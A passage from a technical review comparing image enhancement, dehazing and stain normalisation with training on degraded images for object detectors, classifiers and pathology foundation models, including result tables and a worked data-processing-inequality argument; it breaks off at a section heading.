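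The learned 1×1 version raised night accuracy by 10.2 points, about a third of the 31-point gap between day and night. Daytime accuracy fell by 0.8 points, which could be chance with 3,000 images. The learned version differs from plain equalisation mainly in how strongly it stretches each image, so an unsuitable clip limit seems to explain much of the standard methods' poor performance. The night gain also shows that the images held information the classifier had not been using.

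The gains are much smaller for the detector. On ExDark, plain CLAHE lowered mAP by 0.023, and the best learned version raised it by 0.006, a difference that another sample of photographs might reverse. Otsuka and colleagues give no daylight score for comparable scenes, so it is unclear how much darkness had lowered this detector's mAP. They also counted only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5, so a higher mAP could mean that a correction improved the ranking of the boxes or only that it lifted correct boxes above the threshold.

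Otsuka and colleagues designed the method that performed best, so others need to repeat the comparison. The best grid also differs between tasks, and a user would have to choose one before seeing the results. The paper's finding that the standard methods fail is more reliable than the size of its reported gain, because a company has little reason to publish a 0.006 improvement unless larger ones were hard to get.

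The correction that best restores a photograph's appearance may not be the one that most helps a model recognise what is in it. In a test on wrongly exposed photographs, IA-3DLUT came closest to the photographer's version by the usual pixel-by-pixel measure, and ZeroDCE++ came last. On the CODaN night images, IA-3DLUT raised accuracy to only 53.2%, while ZeroDCE++ raised it to 58.9%. The two tests used different images, but the reversed ranking is still a good reason to judge a correction by the model's accuracy.

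None of the four enhancement networks in the comparison, including these two, improved detection on ExDark. However, *Unifying Amplitude-Phase Coupling and Reliable Endogenous Priors for Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) placed its own enhancement method in front of a COCO-trained YOLOv8, without retraining the detector, and found better detection on a random tenth of ExDark. It attributes the improvement partly to less overexposure around lamps.

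### Invariants from the physics of light

*Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior* (Lengyel, Garg and colleagues, 2021), the source of CODaN, makes a stronger case for normalisation than the tests of standard CLAHE do. Its method calculates quantities that should stay the same when the lighting changes, rather than stretching an image until it looks right.

The light E that a matte surface sends to the camera is roughly the illumination i times the reflectance R, a property of the material. If the illumination is about the same on both sides of an edge, it cancels when one divides the change in light across the edge by the light itself:

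E_x/E = (i · R_x)/(i · R) = R_x/R

where the subscript x marks the rate of change across the image. In the example of the person and the ground, the difference is 40 and the average is 120, so the ratio is 0.33. At one twentieth of the light, the difference is 2, the average is 6, and the ratio is again 0.33. Unlike linear normalisation, this works separately at each place, so glare in one corner doesn't affect an edge in another.

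Lengyel and colleagues calculate such ratios for brightness and colour, combine them into a single edge map called W, take its logarithm and normalise the result linearly. The division also amplifies noise in dark areas, so they blur the image slightly first. More blur suppresses more noise but removes more detail, and the network learns the best amount during training. The amount it learned from daytime images also worked best at night.

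With W as the first layer, a ResNet-18 trained only on daytime images reached 59.7% on the CODaN night images, compared with 48.3% without it. Daytime accuracy rose slightly, from 80.4% to 81.5%. Inside the network, dark and normal images also produced more similar features. The benefit carried over to two other tasks:

| Task, trained on daytime images | Measure | Without W | With W |
|---|---|---|---|
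| Labelling each pixel, Nighttime Driving | Mean IoU | 34.1 | 41.6 |
| Labelling each pixel, Dark Zurich | Mean IoU | 30.6 | 34.5 |
| Recognising a place by day and night, Tokyo 24/7 | mAP | 79.4 | 83.3 |

CLAHE reaches an mAP of 84.1 in the last of these tests, a good result for a method trained only on daytime images. Whether it helps or harms therefore depends on the task and on the network that receives its output.

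Simple normalisation did not produce W's gain on CODaN. When Lengyel and colleagues normalised each colour image linearly, without W, night accuracy was about 42%, lower than with no normalisation. Recomputing the batch normalisation statistics helped, but less than W did.

These networks were trained with W in place, so their results don't establish how W would perform in front of an existing detector. It would probably do badly, because it outputs edge maps and the detector would have been trained on colour photographs. IA-CLAHE, whose output is still a colour photograph, raised night accuracy on the same dataset by 10.2 points without any change to the classifier, compared with 11.4 points for W.

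Invariance also discards whatever varies with the light, even when that is useful. Lengyel and colleagues tested versions that also ignore shading, the colour of the light or reflections. These versions missed edges between surfaces of weak colour, amplified noise in dark areas and performed worse than W. W also loses valuable colour information, but adding the colour image back as a second input made the results worse. The physical model assumes matte surfaces and a single even light source, and a street with wet asphalt and many lamps violates both assumptions. It also assumes that pixel values are proportional to light, but cameras alter them before saving a file.

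A correction can avoid that last problem by starting from the raw sensor data, as Tesla says its cars do. *FreqAdapt* (2026) trained a processing stage that prepares raw low-light images for a frozen RetinaNet, a one-stage detector. With this stage, the detector reached an mAP of 14.9 on images from a Nikon camera and 18.6 on images from a Sony, compared with 11.8 and 13.8 for an earlier method, GenISP. It beat the best competing methods by only 0.7 and 0.4 points. The way raw data are processed therefore affects a frozen detector's accuracy, but an mAP below 20 leaves most of the problem unsolved.

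### Harm to clear images

A correction that always runs also changes images that don't need it. Kumar and Chadha (2025), in *From Fog to Failure*, measured this for dehazing, which estimates the haze in an image and subtracts it. They trained two dehazing networks on Foggy Cityscapes, a set of street photographs with artificial fog, and placed them in front of unchanged YOLO detectors trained on COCO. The first network, AOD-Net, dehazes the whole image. The second, AOD-NetX, is their own version, which uses a small detector to mark likely objects and then concentrates the dehazing on those regions.

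| Detector and preprocessing | mAP, clear | mAP, foggy |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x, none | 0.564 | 0.485 |
| YOLOv5x, AOD-Net | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| YOLOv5x, AOD-NetX | 0.490 | 0.615 |
| YOLOv8x, none | 0.524 | 0.495 |
| YOLOv8x, AOD-Net | 0.610 | 0.590 |
| YOLOv8x, AOD-NetX | 0.515 | 0.611 |

AOD-NetX gave the best results in fog but made both detectors worse on clear images. Kumar and Chadha suspect that a network trained mainly on fog distorts clear images. If one treats mAP as a simple average over frames, which is only roughly right, AOD-NetX improves YOLOv5x overall when more than about 36% of the frames are foggy, and YOLOv8x when more than about 7% are.

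Plain AOD-Net improved detection in both conditions, so harm to clear images is not inevitable. But on two other sets of hazy images, one with real haze, both dehazing networks lowered the mAP of both detectors. On the real images, YOLOv8x fell from 0.698 to 0.613 with AOD-Net and to 0.531 with AOD-NetX. The paper says that AOD-Net generally helped YOLOv8 on these sets, but the mAP it reports is lower on both. A team that had tested only on the artificial fog would have installed a correction that makes its detector miss more in real haze.

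*UG2* (Vidal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) documented this risk by testing four fixed classifiers on images that had first been sharpened or enlarged. The share of images with at least one correct label rose in more than 60% of experiments on poor video from drones and gliders, but fell in more than 60% of those on better video filmed from the ground, in some cases by more than 16%. Results by weather were similar, with some gains in rain, snow and sun but none under cloud, where the original images were already good. The methods corrected blur and low resolution, not lighting, and both they and the classifiers are now old, but later results for CLAHE and dehazing look much the same.

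Fine-tuning a detector on corrected images doesn't always prevent the harm either. In *Security Fence Inspection at Airports Using Object Detection*, Friederich, Specker and Beyerer (2023) found that CLAHE still lowered the average precision of two of three detectors. They blame overcorrection of images that already had good contrast.

One remedy is to correct only the images that need it. *BioDet* (2025), a system for finding industrial parts, brightens an image only if its pixel values are below 50 out of 255. It left one well-lit dataset unchanged. On a dataset with difficult lighting and cluttered backgrounds, preprocessing improved detection by 13.6% or 17.3%, depending on the model that proposed the object regions. That preprocessing also removed the background, so the share of the improvement due to brightening is unknown. Kumar and Chadha likewise suggest measuring haze first and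 dehazing only images above a set level.

This kind of rule works well for darkness, which is easy to measure. It is less reliable for haze, since a pale image may show fog or a snowfield. The trigger then becomes another component that can fail silently, like the visibility warning in Tesla's cars.

### Interpreting a gain with a frozen detector

If a correction helps a frozen detector, the improvement must come from the new pixel values, because nothing else has changed. The data processing inequality implies that the correction can't have added information about the scene, so a real gain is good evidence that part of the original loss came from a mismatch between the images and the detector. A gain after retraining is weaker evidence, because the detector may have improved for other reasons.

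This inference holds only if the correction does more than raise scores generally. If it raises the scores of people and bushes alike, it does no more than a lower threshold would. Checking precision and mAP without a confidence cutoff can show whether this has happened.

The lack of a gain proves much less, because the correction may simply have been the wrong one. On the CODaN night images, 8×8 CLAHE lowered the score from 50.1% to 47.1%, which on its own might have suggested that the missing information was gone. But IA-CLAHE gained at least 10 points on the same photographs.

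The detector's weights are unchanged, so any new tolerance lies in the preprocessing and covers only the changes that the preprocessing cancels. A gain in one condition therefore doesn't mean that the detector tolerates other changes in lighting. AOD-NetX, for example, helped in artificial fog but did harm in real haze.

The failures that remain after correction are still silent. With the best correction in Otsuka and colleagues' test, the classifier still mislabelled about 40% of the night images, and nothing marked those labels as doubtful. Correction may also make failures harder to notice, because the operator sees a bright picture with good contrast, and a monitor that checks the corrected image may no longer detect that the scene is dark.

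Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend testing each condition separately. If a system preprocesses its images, those tests should therefore cover the correction and the detector together, on clear images as well as dark ones.

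## Image enhancement compared with training on dark images

When correcting images helps a frozen detector, part of its original drop in performance came from a mismatch between those images and its training data. A developer could also remove that mismatch by training the detector on uncorrected dark images. Comparing the two approaches tests the common claim that enhancement networks recover details hidden in the dark.

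The comparison needs two copies of one detector, one trained and tested on dark images and the other trained and tested on enhanced versions of the same images. Because each copy is tested on the kind of image it was trained on, the second should do better only if enhancement makes the objects themselves easier to recognise. If both do equally well, enhancement only corrects a mismatch between training and test images, which training on dark images can also correct. Any accuracy that neither copy regains may be due to information loss, although too little training data can leave the same gap.

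### Twelve enhancers and seven networks

Wu, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Light Enhancement Effect on Classification and Detection*, ran this comparison with three hand-designed enhancers and nine neural ones. They used four classifiers (the convolutional networks VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, and the transformer ViT) and three detectors (RetinaNet, EfficientDet and YOLOv7), all pre-trained on ImageNet.

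The first dataset is Caltech-256, with 30,607 photographs in 257 classes, together with a darkened copy. For a pixel value x between 0 and 1, the darkening is

x_dark = β · (α · x)^γ

with random values of α from 0.9 to 1, β from 0.5 to 1 and γ from 1.5 to 4.5. The formula adds no noise, so an enhancer could reverse it exactly if the files did not round the result. But rounding does matter in the darkest copies. With γ = 4 and α = β = 1, every value below 0.21 becomes 0 on a scale of 256 levels.

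The table gives each classifier's accuracy in per cent. The two columns with enhancement show the accuracy with the best of the twelve enhancers.

| Classifier | Trained and tested on bright | Trained on bright, tested on dark | Trained on bright, tested on enhanced | Trained and tested on dark | Trained and tested on enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 84.8 | 74.2 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 81.2 |
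| ResNet50 | 86.1 | 74.8 | 78.8 | 82.2 | 82.7 |
| DenseNet121 | 84.2 | 75.1 | 78.8 | 79.9 | 80.1 |
| ViT | 91.6 | 85.0 | 88.8 | 90.4 | 90.4 |

VGG19 lost 10.7 points on dark images. The best enhancer restored 6.8 points, and training on dark images without enhancement restored 7.1. Combining the two gave no further gain. For the other classifiers, training on dark images beat the best enhancer by 1 to 3.4 points, even though picking the best of twelve enhancers after the test favours enhancement. Only 4 of the 48 combinations of enhancer and retrained classifier did better than the same classifier trained on plain dark images. The largest gain was 0.5 points, which could be due to chance in a test of 6,123 images.

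After training on dark images, the three convolutional networks were still 3.5 to 4.3 points below their accuracy on bright photographs, while ViT was 1.2 points below. Because all four models received the same pixels, much of the convolutional networks' larger gap probably has a cause other than lost image information.

Of the twelve enhancers, UTV gave all three convolutional networks their best results when they had been trained on bright photographs, but their worst when they were retrained on enhanced images. In the retrained test, UTV lowered VGG19's accuracy from 81.3% to 78.2%. A plausible explanation is that UTV makes dark photographs resemble bright ones but removes useful detail. A team that chose its enhancer by testing a classifier without retraining it would have picked UTV, then lost accuracy by retraining on its output.

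UTV also had the lowest peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of the twelve. PSNR measures, in decibels, how closely an enhanced image matches the bright original pixel by pixel. PSNR would therefore have been a poor guide to the best enhancer for a frozen classifier.

Enhancement did better on Dark Class, a set of 3,853 real low-light photographs in 19 categories that Wu and colleagues collected from the internet and mobile phones. Nineteen of the 48 combinations beat training on the plain images. SNR-Net, an enhancer guided by an estimate of the noise, improved all four classifiers, by 0.4 to 3.1 points. The gains could come from the noise in real photographs, which the darkening formula leaves out, or from the smaller training set, which had 2,688 images instead of 21,424. With only 787 test images, a difference of one or two points could also be chance.

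For the detectors, Wu and colleagues used ExDark, with 3,000 images for training and 2,563 for testing. The table gives mAP in per cent.

| Detector | Trained on plain images | Best enhancer | Worst enhancer | Enhancers that helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 61.4 | 63.2 | 59.7 | 7 of 12 |
| EfficientDet | 60.7 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 1 of 12 |
| YOLOv7 | 76.1 | 75.9 | 70.2 | 0 of 12 |

YOLOv7, by far the strongest of the three detectors, did worse with every enhancer. Wu and colleagues conclude that enhancement does not notably help these tasks and sometimes harms performance. Their conclusion fits the detection results better than the Dark Class results. The drone benchmark described earlier covers only half of this comparison, because it includes detectors trained on darkened images but none trained on enhanced ones.

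### Why enhancement adds no information but may still help

Wu and colleagues argue in words that enhancement adds no new information to an image. The data processing inequality, introduced earlier, makes this exact, and its proof is short. Let y be the true class, x the dark image and z the enhanced one. There are two ways to add up what x and z together reveal about y:

I(x, y) + I(z, y | x) = I(z, y) + I(x, y | z)

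where the bar means "once the following is known". An enhancer computes z from x alone, so z reveals nothing more about y to someone who already knows x. The second term on the left is therefore zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, which leaves I(x, y) ≥ I(z, y).

Suppose a pixel has the value 5 if it shows a person and 4 if it shows the ground, and both are equally likely. The pixel then carries one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Multiplying the values by 20 gives 100 and 80, and the pixel still carries one bit. An enhancer that smooths both values to 90 removes that information.

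The inequality limits what an ideal detector could achieve, but a real one has to learn from a finite number of examples. Suppose a detector finds people by their brightness, a person is always twice as bright as the ground, and the photographs were taken at ten light levels. The detector has to learn a separate brightness cut-off for each level, so 20 training photographs give it only two examples per level. If preprocessing first divides each image by its average brightness, the detector needs only one cut-off and can learn it from all 20 photographs. With 20,000 photographs, it could learn all ten cut-offs well and would hardly need the preprocessing.

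Pre-training can also favour enhancement, because a network pre-trained on bright photographs needs less adjustment when its new training images are bright too. Both effects should shrink as the training set grows. Wu and colleagues found gains in 19 of 48 combinations on the small dataset and 4 of 48 on the large one, which is consistent with this, but the two datasets also differ in other ways.

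### Missing baselines in later studies

More recent papers on enhancement often report better detection as well. Some of them don't include a comparison with a detector trained on the same images without enhancement, so they can't show that enhancement caused the improvement.

Wang, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP-Driven Data Modeling*, fine-tuned a YOLOv5 detector on ExDark images processed by each of about twenty enhancers. The mAP ranged from 0.582 to 0.751, and their own enhancer scored highest. They report that it led by at least 0.11, but the runner-up scored 0.740, so the lead was 0.011. They give no result for YOLOv5 fine-tuned on the unenhanced images, so their results rank the enhancers but don't show whether enhancement helps at all. Their test of pixel-by-pixel labelling on night-time street scenes lacks the same baseline.

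Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Perfection*, trained YOLOv7 on ExDark images processed by ten enhancers and measured mAPs from 79.3 to 81.3. Again, there was no baseline trained on unenhanced images. The 76.1 that Wu and colleagues measured for unenhanced images can't serve as that baseline, because they trained on 3,000 images and Cao and colleagues on 5,896. Cao and colleagues also show a cat whose detection score rose from 0.39 to 0.91 after enhancement, but this is a single example.

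*AMIEOD* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does include the baseline, a YOLOv3 detector trained on 5,896 unenhanced ExDark images, which reached an mAP of 76.5. With each of four separately trained enhancers, the mAP changed by between −0.8 and +0.6 points. This agrees with the 2024 study's finding that a separate enhancer makes little difference once the detector has trained on dark images.

### Training the enhancer together with the detector

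Developers usually train a separate enhancer to produce pictures that people like. Joint training uses the detector's errors to adjust both the detector and the enhancer, so the enhancer learns changes that help detection, even if they make the picture look worse.

Image-adaptive YOLO, from 2022, is an early example of training image enhancement to reduce detection error. A small network takes a shrunken copy of the image and sets 15 parameters for a series of filters that remove fog and adjust colour, tone and sharpness. The filtered image then goes to a YOLOv3 detector. Every filter is differentiable, so it is possible during training to calculate how a small change in a parameter would affect the detection error.

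In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) list the method as raising mAP on real hazy photographs from 28.82 to 37.08. A plain YOLOv3 trained on the same data reached 30.80, so the training data account for about 2 of the 8.3 points and the filters for the other 6.3. This is a substantial gain over a fair baseline, but the training images had artificial fog and the test images had real haze, which left some mismatch for the filters to reduce. On ExDark, where the training and test images come from the same collection, Huang and colleagues put the method's advantage over plain YOLOv3 at only 1.3 points.

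AMIEOD, the method of Huang and colleagues, combines several enhancers:

1. It makes three enhanced versions of each training image, one with a fixed enhancer, one with an enhancer that learns along with the detector, and one with the filters of image-adaptive YOLO.
2. It trains the detector on all three versions and the original.
3. It finds the version with the lowest detection error and adjusts the enhancers so that their outputs move closer to it.
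4. After this training, a separate network learns to choose the best version for each new image.

The full system reached an mAP of 82.1 on ExDark, 5.6 points above plain YOLOv3. But most of this gain remains when the detector receives plain images in use:

| Training | Images in use | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Plain images only | Plain | 76.5 |
| Four versions, without step 3 | Plain | 78.3 |
| Four versions, with step 3 | Plain | 81.9 |
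| Four versions, with step 3 | Best single enhancer | 82.0 |
| Full system | Chosen for each image | 82.1 |

Enhancing images when the detector is in use contributes at most 0.2 of the 5.6 points. The rest comes from training, where the enhancers mainly give the detector more varied images to learn from. The plain YOLOv3 trained on the same photographs without this variety, so it is only partly a fair baseline. A stricter baseline would train on four copies of each photograph with random changes in brightness and contrast.

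The way AMIEOD weights its errors may also matter. During joint training, the total error is

L = 0.8 · L_match + 0.2 · L_det

where L_match measures how far the versions are from the best one, and L_det is the average detection error. The factor of 0.2 also makes the detector's learning steps smaller, which can change the result by itself. When Huang and colleagues raised it to 0.7, mAP fell to 78.2. The gain over the plain detector was also much smaller for YOLOv7, at 0.5 points.

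On one set of night-time pedestrian images, Huang and colleagues report that AMIEOD raised recall from 84.8% to 87.6%, which means the detector still missed about one pedestrian in eight. Precision fell from 93.3% to 89.3%, but they suspect that some of the apparent false alarms are real objects that nobody labelled.

### How restoration can mislead recognition

A restored image can also contain convincing detail that is wrong. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Restore What Matters*, using faces filmed from far away through turbulent air. Many different sharp faces could have produced the same blurred one, so the restoration network relies on patterns learned in training, such as the symmetry of faces and the usual position of their features. The network may straighten a crooked nose, for example, and so remove a feature that distinguishes that person.

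The table compares four ways of handling the videos. The first measure is the share of genuine matches that the system accepts when it also accepts 0.1% of false ones. The last measure is the share of known people that it fails to identify at a false identification rate of 1%, so lower is better.

| Method | Genuine matches accepted | Right person among the top 20 | Known people missed |
|---|---|---|---|
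| No restoration | 62.6% | 87.2% | 51.2% |
| Restoration of all videos | 63.5% | 86.5% | 51.6% |
| Restoration of poor videos only | 63.3% | 86.9% | 49.9% |
| The same, with joint training | 64.1% | 87.4% | 49.9% |

Restoring every video improved one measure and worsened the other two. A small classifier that skipped good-quality videos reduced the harm, and adding joint training beat no restoration on all three measures. But the differences are small, and even the best system missed half of the known people. The comparison lacks a recogniser trained further on unrestored videos, so part of the final gain may come from the recogniser adapting to poor images.

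The same problem could affect a search. A restoration network trained mostly on empty hillsides might turn a faint person into grass or rock, and the detector would find nobody in a clear and convincing picture. Guo and colleagues tested face recognition, not object detection, so how often this happens is unknown.

### Dehazing and training on haze

Researchers made the same comparison for fog before they made it for darkness. In *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017), Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool introduced the Foggy Cityscapes images. They found that training their models on foggy scenes helped, but that dehazing brought no clear benefit after that training. Taylor and colleagues list a rise in average precision for cars from 30.5 to 35.3 on a set of only 33 real foggy images.

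Taylor and colleagues describe a 2023 method that adapts a detector to fog by training it on labelled clear images and unlabelled foggy ones. It raised mAP on Foggy Cityscapes from 23.4 to 42.3, close to the 45.6 of an "oracle", which usually means a detector trained with labels for the foggy images. Most of the recoverable loss therefore came from the mismatch between clear training images and foggy test images, and the method recovered it without restoring any images.

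Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing*, compared six dehazing networks on hazy drone images from the HazyDet dataset. They used a Faster R-CNN detector trained first on clear images and then on dehazed ones. The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5.

| Dehazing network | Detector trained on clear images | Detector trained on dehazed images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 68.0 |
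| PSMB-Net | 65.0 | 68.9 |
| DehazeFormer | 61.6 | 68.6 |
| DCIL | 56.2 | 67.7 |
| ASTA | 54.0 | 67.7 |
| LFD-Net | 51.9 | 63.5 |
| SpA-GAN | 47.3 | 63.1 |

With the detector trained on clear images, the best and worst dehazing networks differ by 17.7 points. The gap shrinks to 5.8 points when the detector is trained on dehazed images, and the best network then scores only 0.9 points above the baseline of 68.0, which uses no dehazing. Zhou and colleagues don't state how they trained this baseline. If they used hazy images, as seems likely, that training alone added 12.6 points, while putting the best dehazing network in front of the detector trained on clear images added 9.6.

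Their results differ for segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. With a U-Net trained on dehazed drone images, DehazeFormer raised the mean IoU from 30.95 to 36.18, while SpA-GAN lowered it to 13.62. The choice of dehazing network can therefore still matter after retraining. Segmentation depends on exact boundaries, which haze blurs, and a good dehazing network may make them easier for a simple model to learn. It can't have added information about the boundaries, but it may have supplied knowledge that the U-Net's training set was too small to provide.

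Dehazing networks also perform worse when their training images differ from the images they are used on. Zhou and colleagues trained eight of them on artificial haze and tested them on real hazy satellite images, where their PSNR ranged from 10.8 to 15.6 decibels. When trained on real haze, they scored between 20.4 and 25.2 decibels. A 10-decibel drop means the average squared error is ten times as large.

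### Detection from raw sensor data

All the enhancers described so far start from a finished picture. A camera can lose detail when it makes this picture from the unprocessed sensor data (RAW data), as in the earlier example of glare, and no later enhancement can restore that detail.

Wang and colleagues describe the usual steps in a camera's image processing. The camera fills in the missing colours at each pixel from its neighbours, corrects for the colour of the light, converts the colours to a standard form, and applies a tone curve and gamma correction, which set the brightness and contrast. It then saves the result, usually with 256 levels per colour.

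Suppose a sensor records values up to 16,383, and two dark areas read 20 and 28. Gamma correction alone would give them levels 12 and 14 out of 255. Many cameras also apply an S-shaped tone curve, which darkens shadows to increase the contrast elsewhere. With the curve 3t² − 2t³, where t is the gamma-corrected value between 0 and 1, both areas end up at level 2. Brightening the finished picture can't separate them, but a detector that received the RAW data could still use the difference.

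The camera also spreads each pixel's noise to its neighbours when it fills in missing colours, so averaging many pixels removes less noise than it would if the noise in each pixel were independent. Wang and colleagues found that an enhancer trained with noise added to simulated RAW data produced better pictures than one trained with noise added to finished images. This supports the view that the camera's processing changes the noise in ways that matter, although they measured picture quality, not detection.

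To find out whether a camera discards information that matters for detection, one could train one detector on RAW data and another on the finished pictures from the same exposures, with the same labels. If the RAW detector finds more objects, and still does after the finished pictures are enhanced, the camera probably discarded something useful. If it finds fewer, the RAW data may still contain more information, because most pre-trained detectors learned from finished pictures and are at a disadvantage with RAW data. The comparison should therefore also include detectors trained from scratch.

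The results for *FreqAdapt* given earlier don't settle this, because they compare different ways of preparing RAW data for a frozen detector. The same test would be useful for Tesla's photon counting. Huang and colleagues also list LightStar-YOLO, which converts finished pictures back into approximate RAW data before detection. It reached an mAP of 78.6 on ExDark, 2.1 points above plain YOLOv3. Because it used only the finished pictures, the gain can't come from anything the camera had discarded.

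## Stain and contrast normalisation in medical images

Training a detector on dark or hazy images requires labelled examples of the new conditions. Hospitals often lack these, so researchers who study tissue slides from several sites usually correct the images instead. They can test a correction directly by training a second model to predict which hospital each corrected image came from. If the model succeeds, the correction left some of the differences between hospitals in place, even if the images look alike. Failure doesn't prove that the differences are gone, because a stronger model might still detect them. The test also doesn't show whether a diagnostic model relies on any remaining differences, so researchers need to check the diagnoses as well.

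### How laboratories and X-ray machines change an image

Thin slices of tissue are nearly transparent, so laboratories stain them with two dyes. Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns most of the rest pink. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, list what varies between hospitals. Freezing and formalin leave different marks on the tissue, the colour depends on the dye recipe and staining time, and scanners differ in calibration, resolution and file compression. In the example images of *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), tissue from a hospital in Utrecht is markedly more purple than tissue from Radboud, another Dutch hospital.

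An X-ray image has no colour, but its contrast depends on the machine. Tissue of thickness d lets through a fraction e^(−μd) of the rays, where μ measures how strongly the tissue absorbs them. A higher tube voltage makes the rays more penetrating and reduces the difference in μ between bone and soft tissue, so the contrast falls. A lower dose means fewer photons and more shot noise. Rays that scatter in the body add a haze-like veil to the image. The manufacturer's software then adjusts the contrast again.

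The direction of the rays also affects the image. Patients who can stand usually get a posteroanterior (PA) view, with the rays entering through the back. Patients too ill to stand often get an anteroposterior (AP) view from a portable machine, and this view makes the heart look larger.

### Stain normalisation step by step

Reinhard normalisation, one of the two common methods, gives each colour channel the mean and spread of a reference image. It is the linear normalisation described earlier, applied in a colour space that separates brightness from colour. Macenko normalisation instead estimates how much of each dye a pixel contains. It relies on optical density,

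OD = −log₁₀(I/I₀)

where I is the light that passes through the tissue and I₀ the light that passes through clear glass. Each dye lets through a fraction of the light, so the fractions multiply and the optical densities add. For a pixel with an amount h of haematoxylin and e of eosin,

OD = h · H + e · E

where H and E are the dyes' colours, each with a value for red, green and blue. The method then works as follows:

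1. Convert every pixel to optical density and drop the nearly clear ones.
2. Treat the three densities of each pixel as a point in space. With only two dyes, the points lie close to a plane, which the method finds.
3. Measure the direction of each point within the plane. Pixels dominated by one dye lie at the two extremes, so the 1st and 99th percentiles of the directions give H and E.
4. Solve the equation for h and e in every pixel.
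5. Rescale h and e so that their 99th percentiles match those of the reference image.
6. Recombine the new amounts with the reference image's dye colours and convert the result back to light.

Suppose a laboratory leaves its slides in haematoxylin too long, and the nuclei take up twice as much dye. A nucleus that should let through 50% of the red light now lets through 25%, and its optical density rises from 0.30 to 0.60. If the reference slide has the normal amount of dye, step 5 halves the optical density and brings the transmitted light back to 50%.

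Macenko normalisation can remove medical information when it scales a slide's stain concentrations to match a reference 99th percentile. Cancer cells often have darker nuclei, so a slide full of tumour may have a high 99th percentile because of the disease. The method also recolours each pixel separately, so it leaves the scanner's sharpness and most compression artefacts unchanged.

### Recovering the hospital after normalisation

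Howard and colleagues applied the test to The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection with slides from many hospitals. For each of six cancers, they trained a network to predict which hospital each slide came from. They measured success by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is 0.5 for random guessing. Here, the AUROC is the probability that the network gives a random slide from a hospital a higher score for that hospital than it gives a random slide from elsewhere.

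Without normalisation, the average AUROC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 across the six cancers. With every normalisation method tested, it stayed above 0.85 for all six. Normalisation evened out some differences in average colour but had little effect on texture, meaning the way neighbouring pixels vary together.

Hospitals also treat different patients, so the network could in principle have recognised the patients instead of the laboratory, but a model given only clinical data, such as age and tumour stage, reached an average AUROC of just 0.623. Howard and colleagues also artificially changed the staining on 23 slides from a single hospital and trained a network to pick them out from the slides of 69 patients, which it did perfectly. Normalisation failed to remove this artificial difference. The most effective method, conversion to grey, lowered the AUROC only to 0.934.

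*Biased data, biased AI* later used features from two networks to predict which hospital a slide came from, on slides from more than 140 institutions. Accuracy was over 86% with a network trained to classify cancers and 70% with one pre-trained on non-medical pictures, so a network can pick up a hospital's signature without having been trained on tissue.

### How a hospital signature inflates accuracy

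Suppose hospital A contributes 100 slides, 80 of them with a certain mutation, and hospital B contributes 100 slides, 20 of them with the mutation. A model that identifies only the hospital can predict "mutation" for every slide from A and "no mutation" for every slide from B, and be right 80% of the time. Tests on new slides from the same two hospitals would confirm that accuracy, but at a third hospital the model's predictions would be no better than guesses.

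Howard and colleagues measured this effect by testing models in two ways. In the standard test, slides from the same hospital could appear in both the training and test sets. In the stricter test, each hospital's slides appeared in only one of the two sets. The table gives the AUROC for some of the characteristics that the models predicted from slides without stain normalisation.

| Characteristic and cancer | Hospitals shared | Hospitals separate |
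|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry, squamous lung | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| ALK gene fusion, lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| Three years without progression, squamous lung | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mucinous tissue type, colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Across 58 characteristics, the AUROC fell by an average of 0.069. Of the 56 that the models could predict in the standard test, 20 (36%) were no longer detectable in the stricter one. Characteristics with a clear basis in the tissue, such as tumour grade, mostly remained detectable. Some of the drop may come from real differences between patients, and rare mutations give noisy results, so staining doesn't explain all of it.

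Reinhard normalisation reduced the share of characteristics that became undetectable from 36% to 27%, and Macenko normalisation reduced it to 17.5%. Howard and colleagues recommend normalising slides, but they also want developers to avoid putting slides from the same hospital in both the training and test sets, because normalised images can still give inflated results.

### Hospital signatures in foundation models

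A pathology foundation model is a large network trained on millions of unlabelled tissue images. It turns a small image, called a patch, into a list of features, which developers use to train simple classifiers for particular diagnoses. Since the training images come from many laboratories, one might expect the features not to vary with the staining.

Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, tested nine such models and found that they do not eliminate these effects. For most of the models, a linear classifier using the model's features could identify which of five sites a patch came from with over 90% accuracy, and could distinguish two Dutch hospitals almost perfectly. After Reinhard or Macenko normalisation, accuracy for most models was still over 80% on the five sites, where guessing would give 20%, and over 97% on the two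 hospitals, where guessing would give 50%. Normalisation reduced the accuracy of nearest-neighbour classifiers more. It seems to remove the most prominent part of a site's signature but leave subtler parts that a linear classifier can still use.

Kömen and colleagues then tested diagnosis by training classifiers on tumour patches from one Dutch hospital and healthy patches from the other, and reversing the pairing in the test. Accuracy fell from over 90% with balanced training data to below 50%, and for some models below 20%. Normalisation raised accuracy, but not to the 50% expected from guessing. In a similar experiment, *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) found that several models had an AUROC near zero after Reinhard normalisation, which means they almost always ranked healthy patches as more suspicious than tumour patches.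 Real training sets are rarely this unbalanced, but the experiments show that a classifier will use a hospital's signature if it predicts the label.

Normalisation may also remove some medical signal. *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025) reports that Macenko normalisation made the features less specific to the slide and, to a smaller degree, to the disease.

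### PathoROB before and after correction

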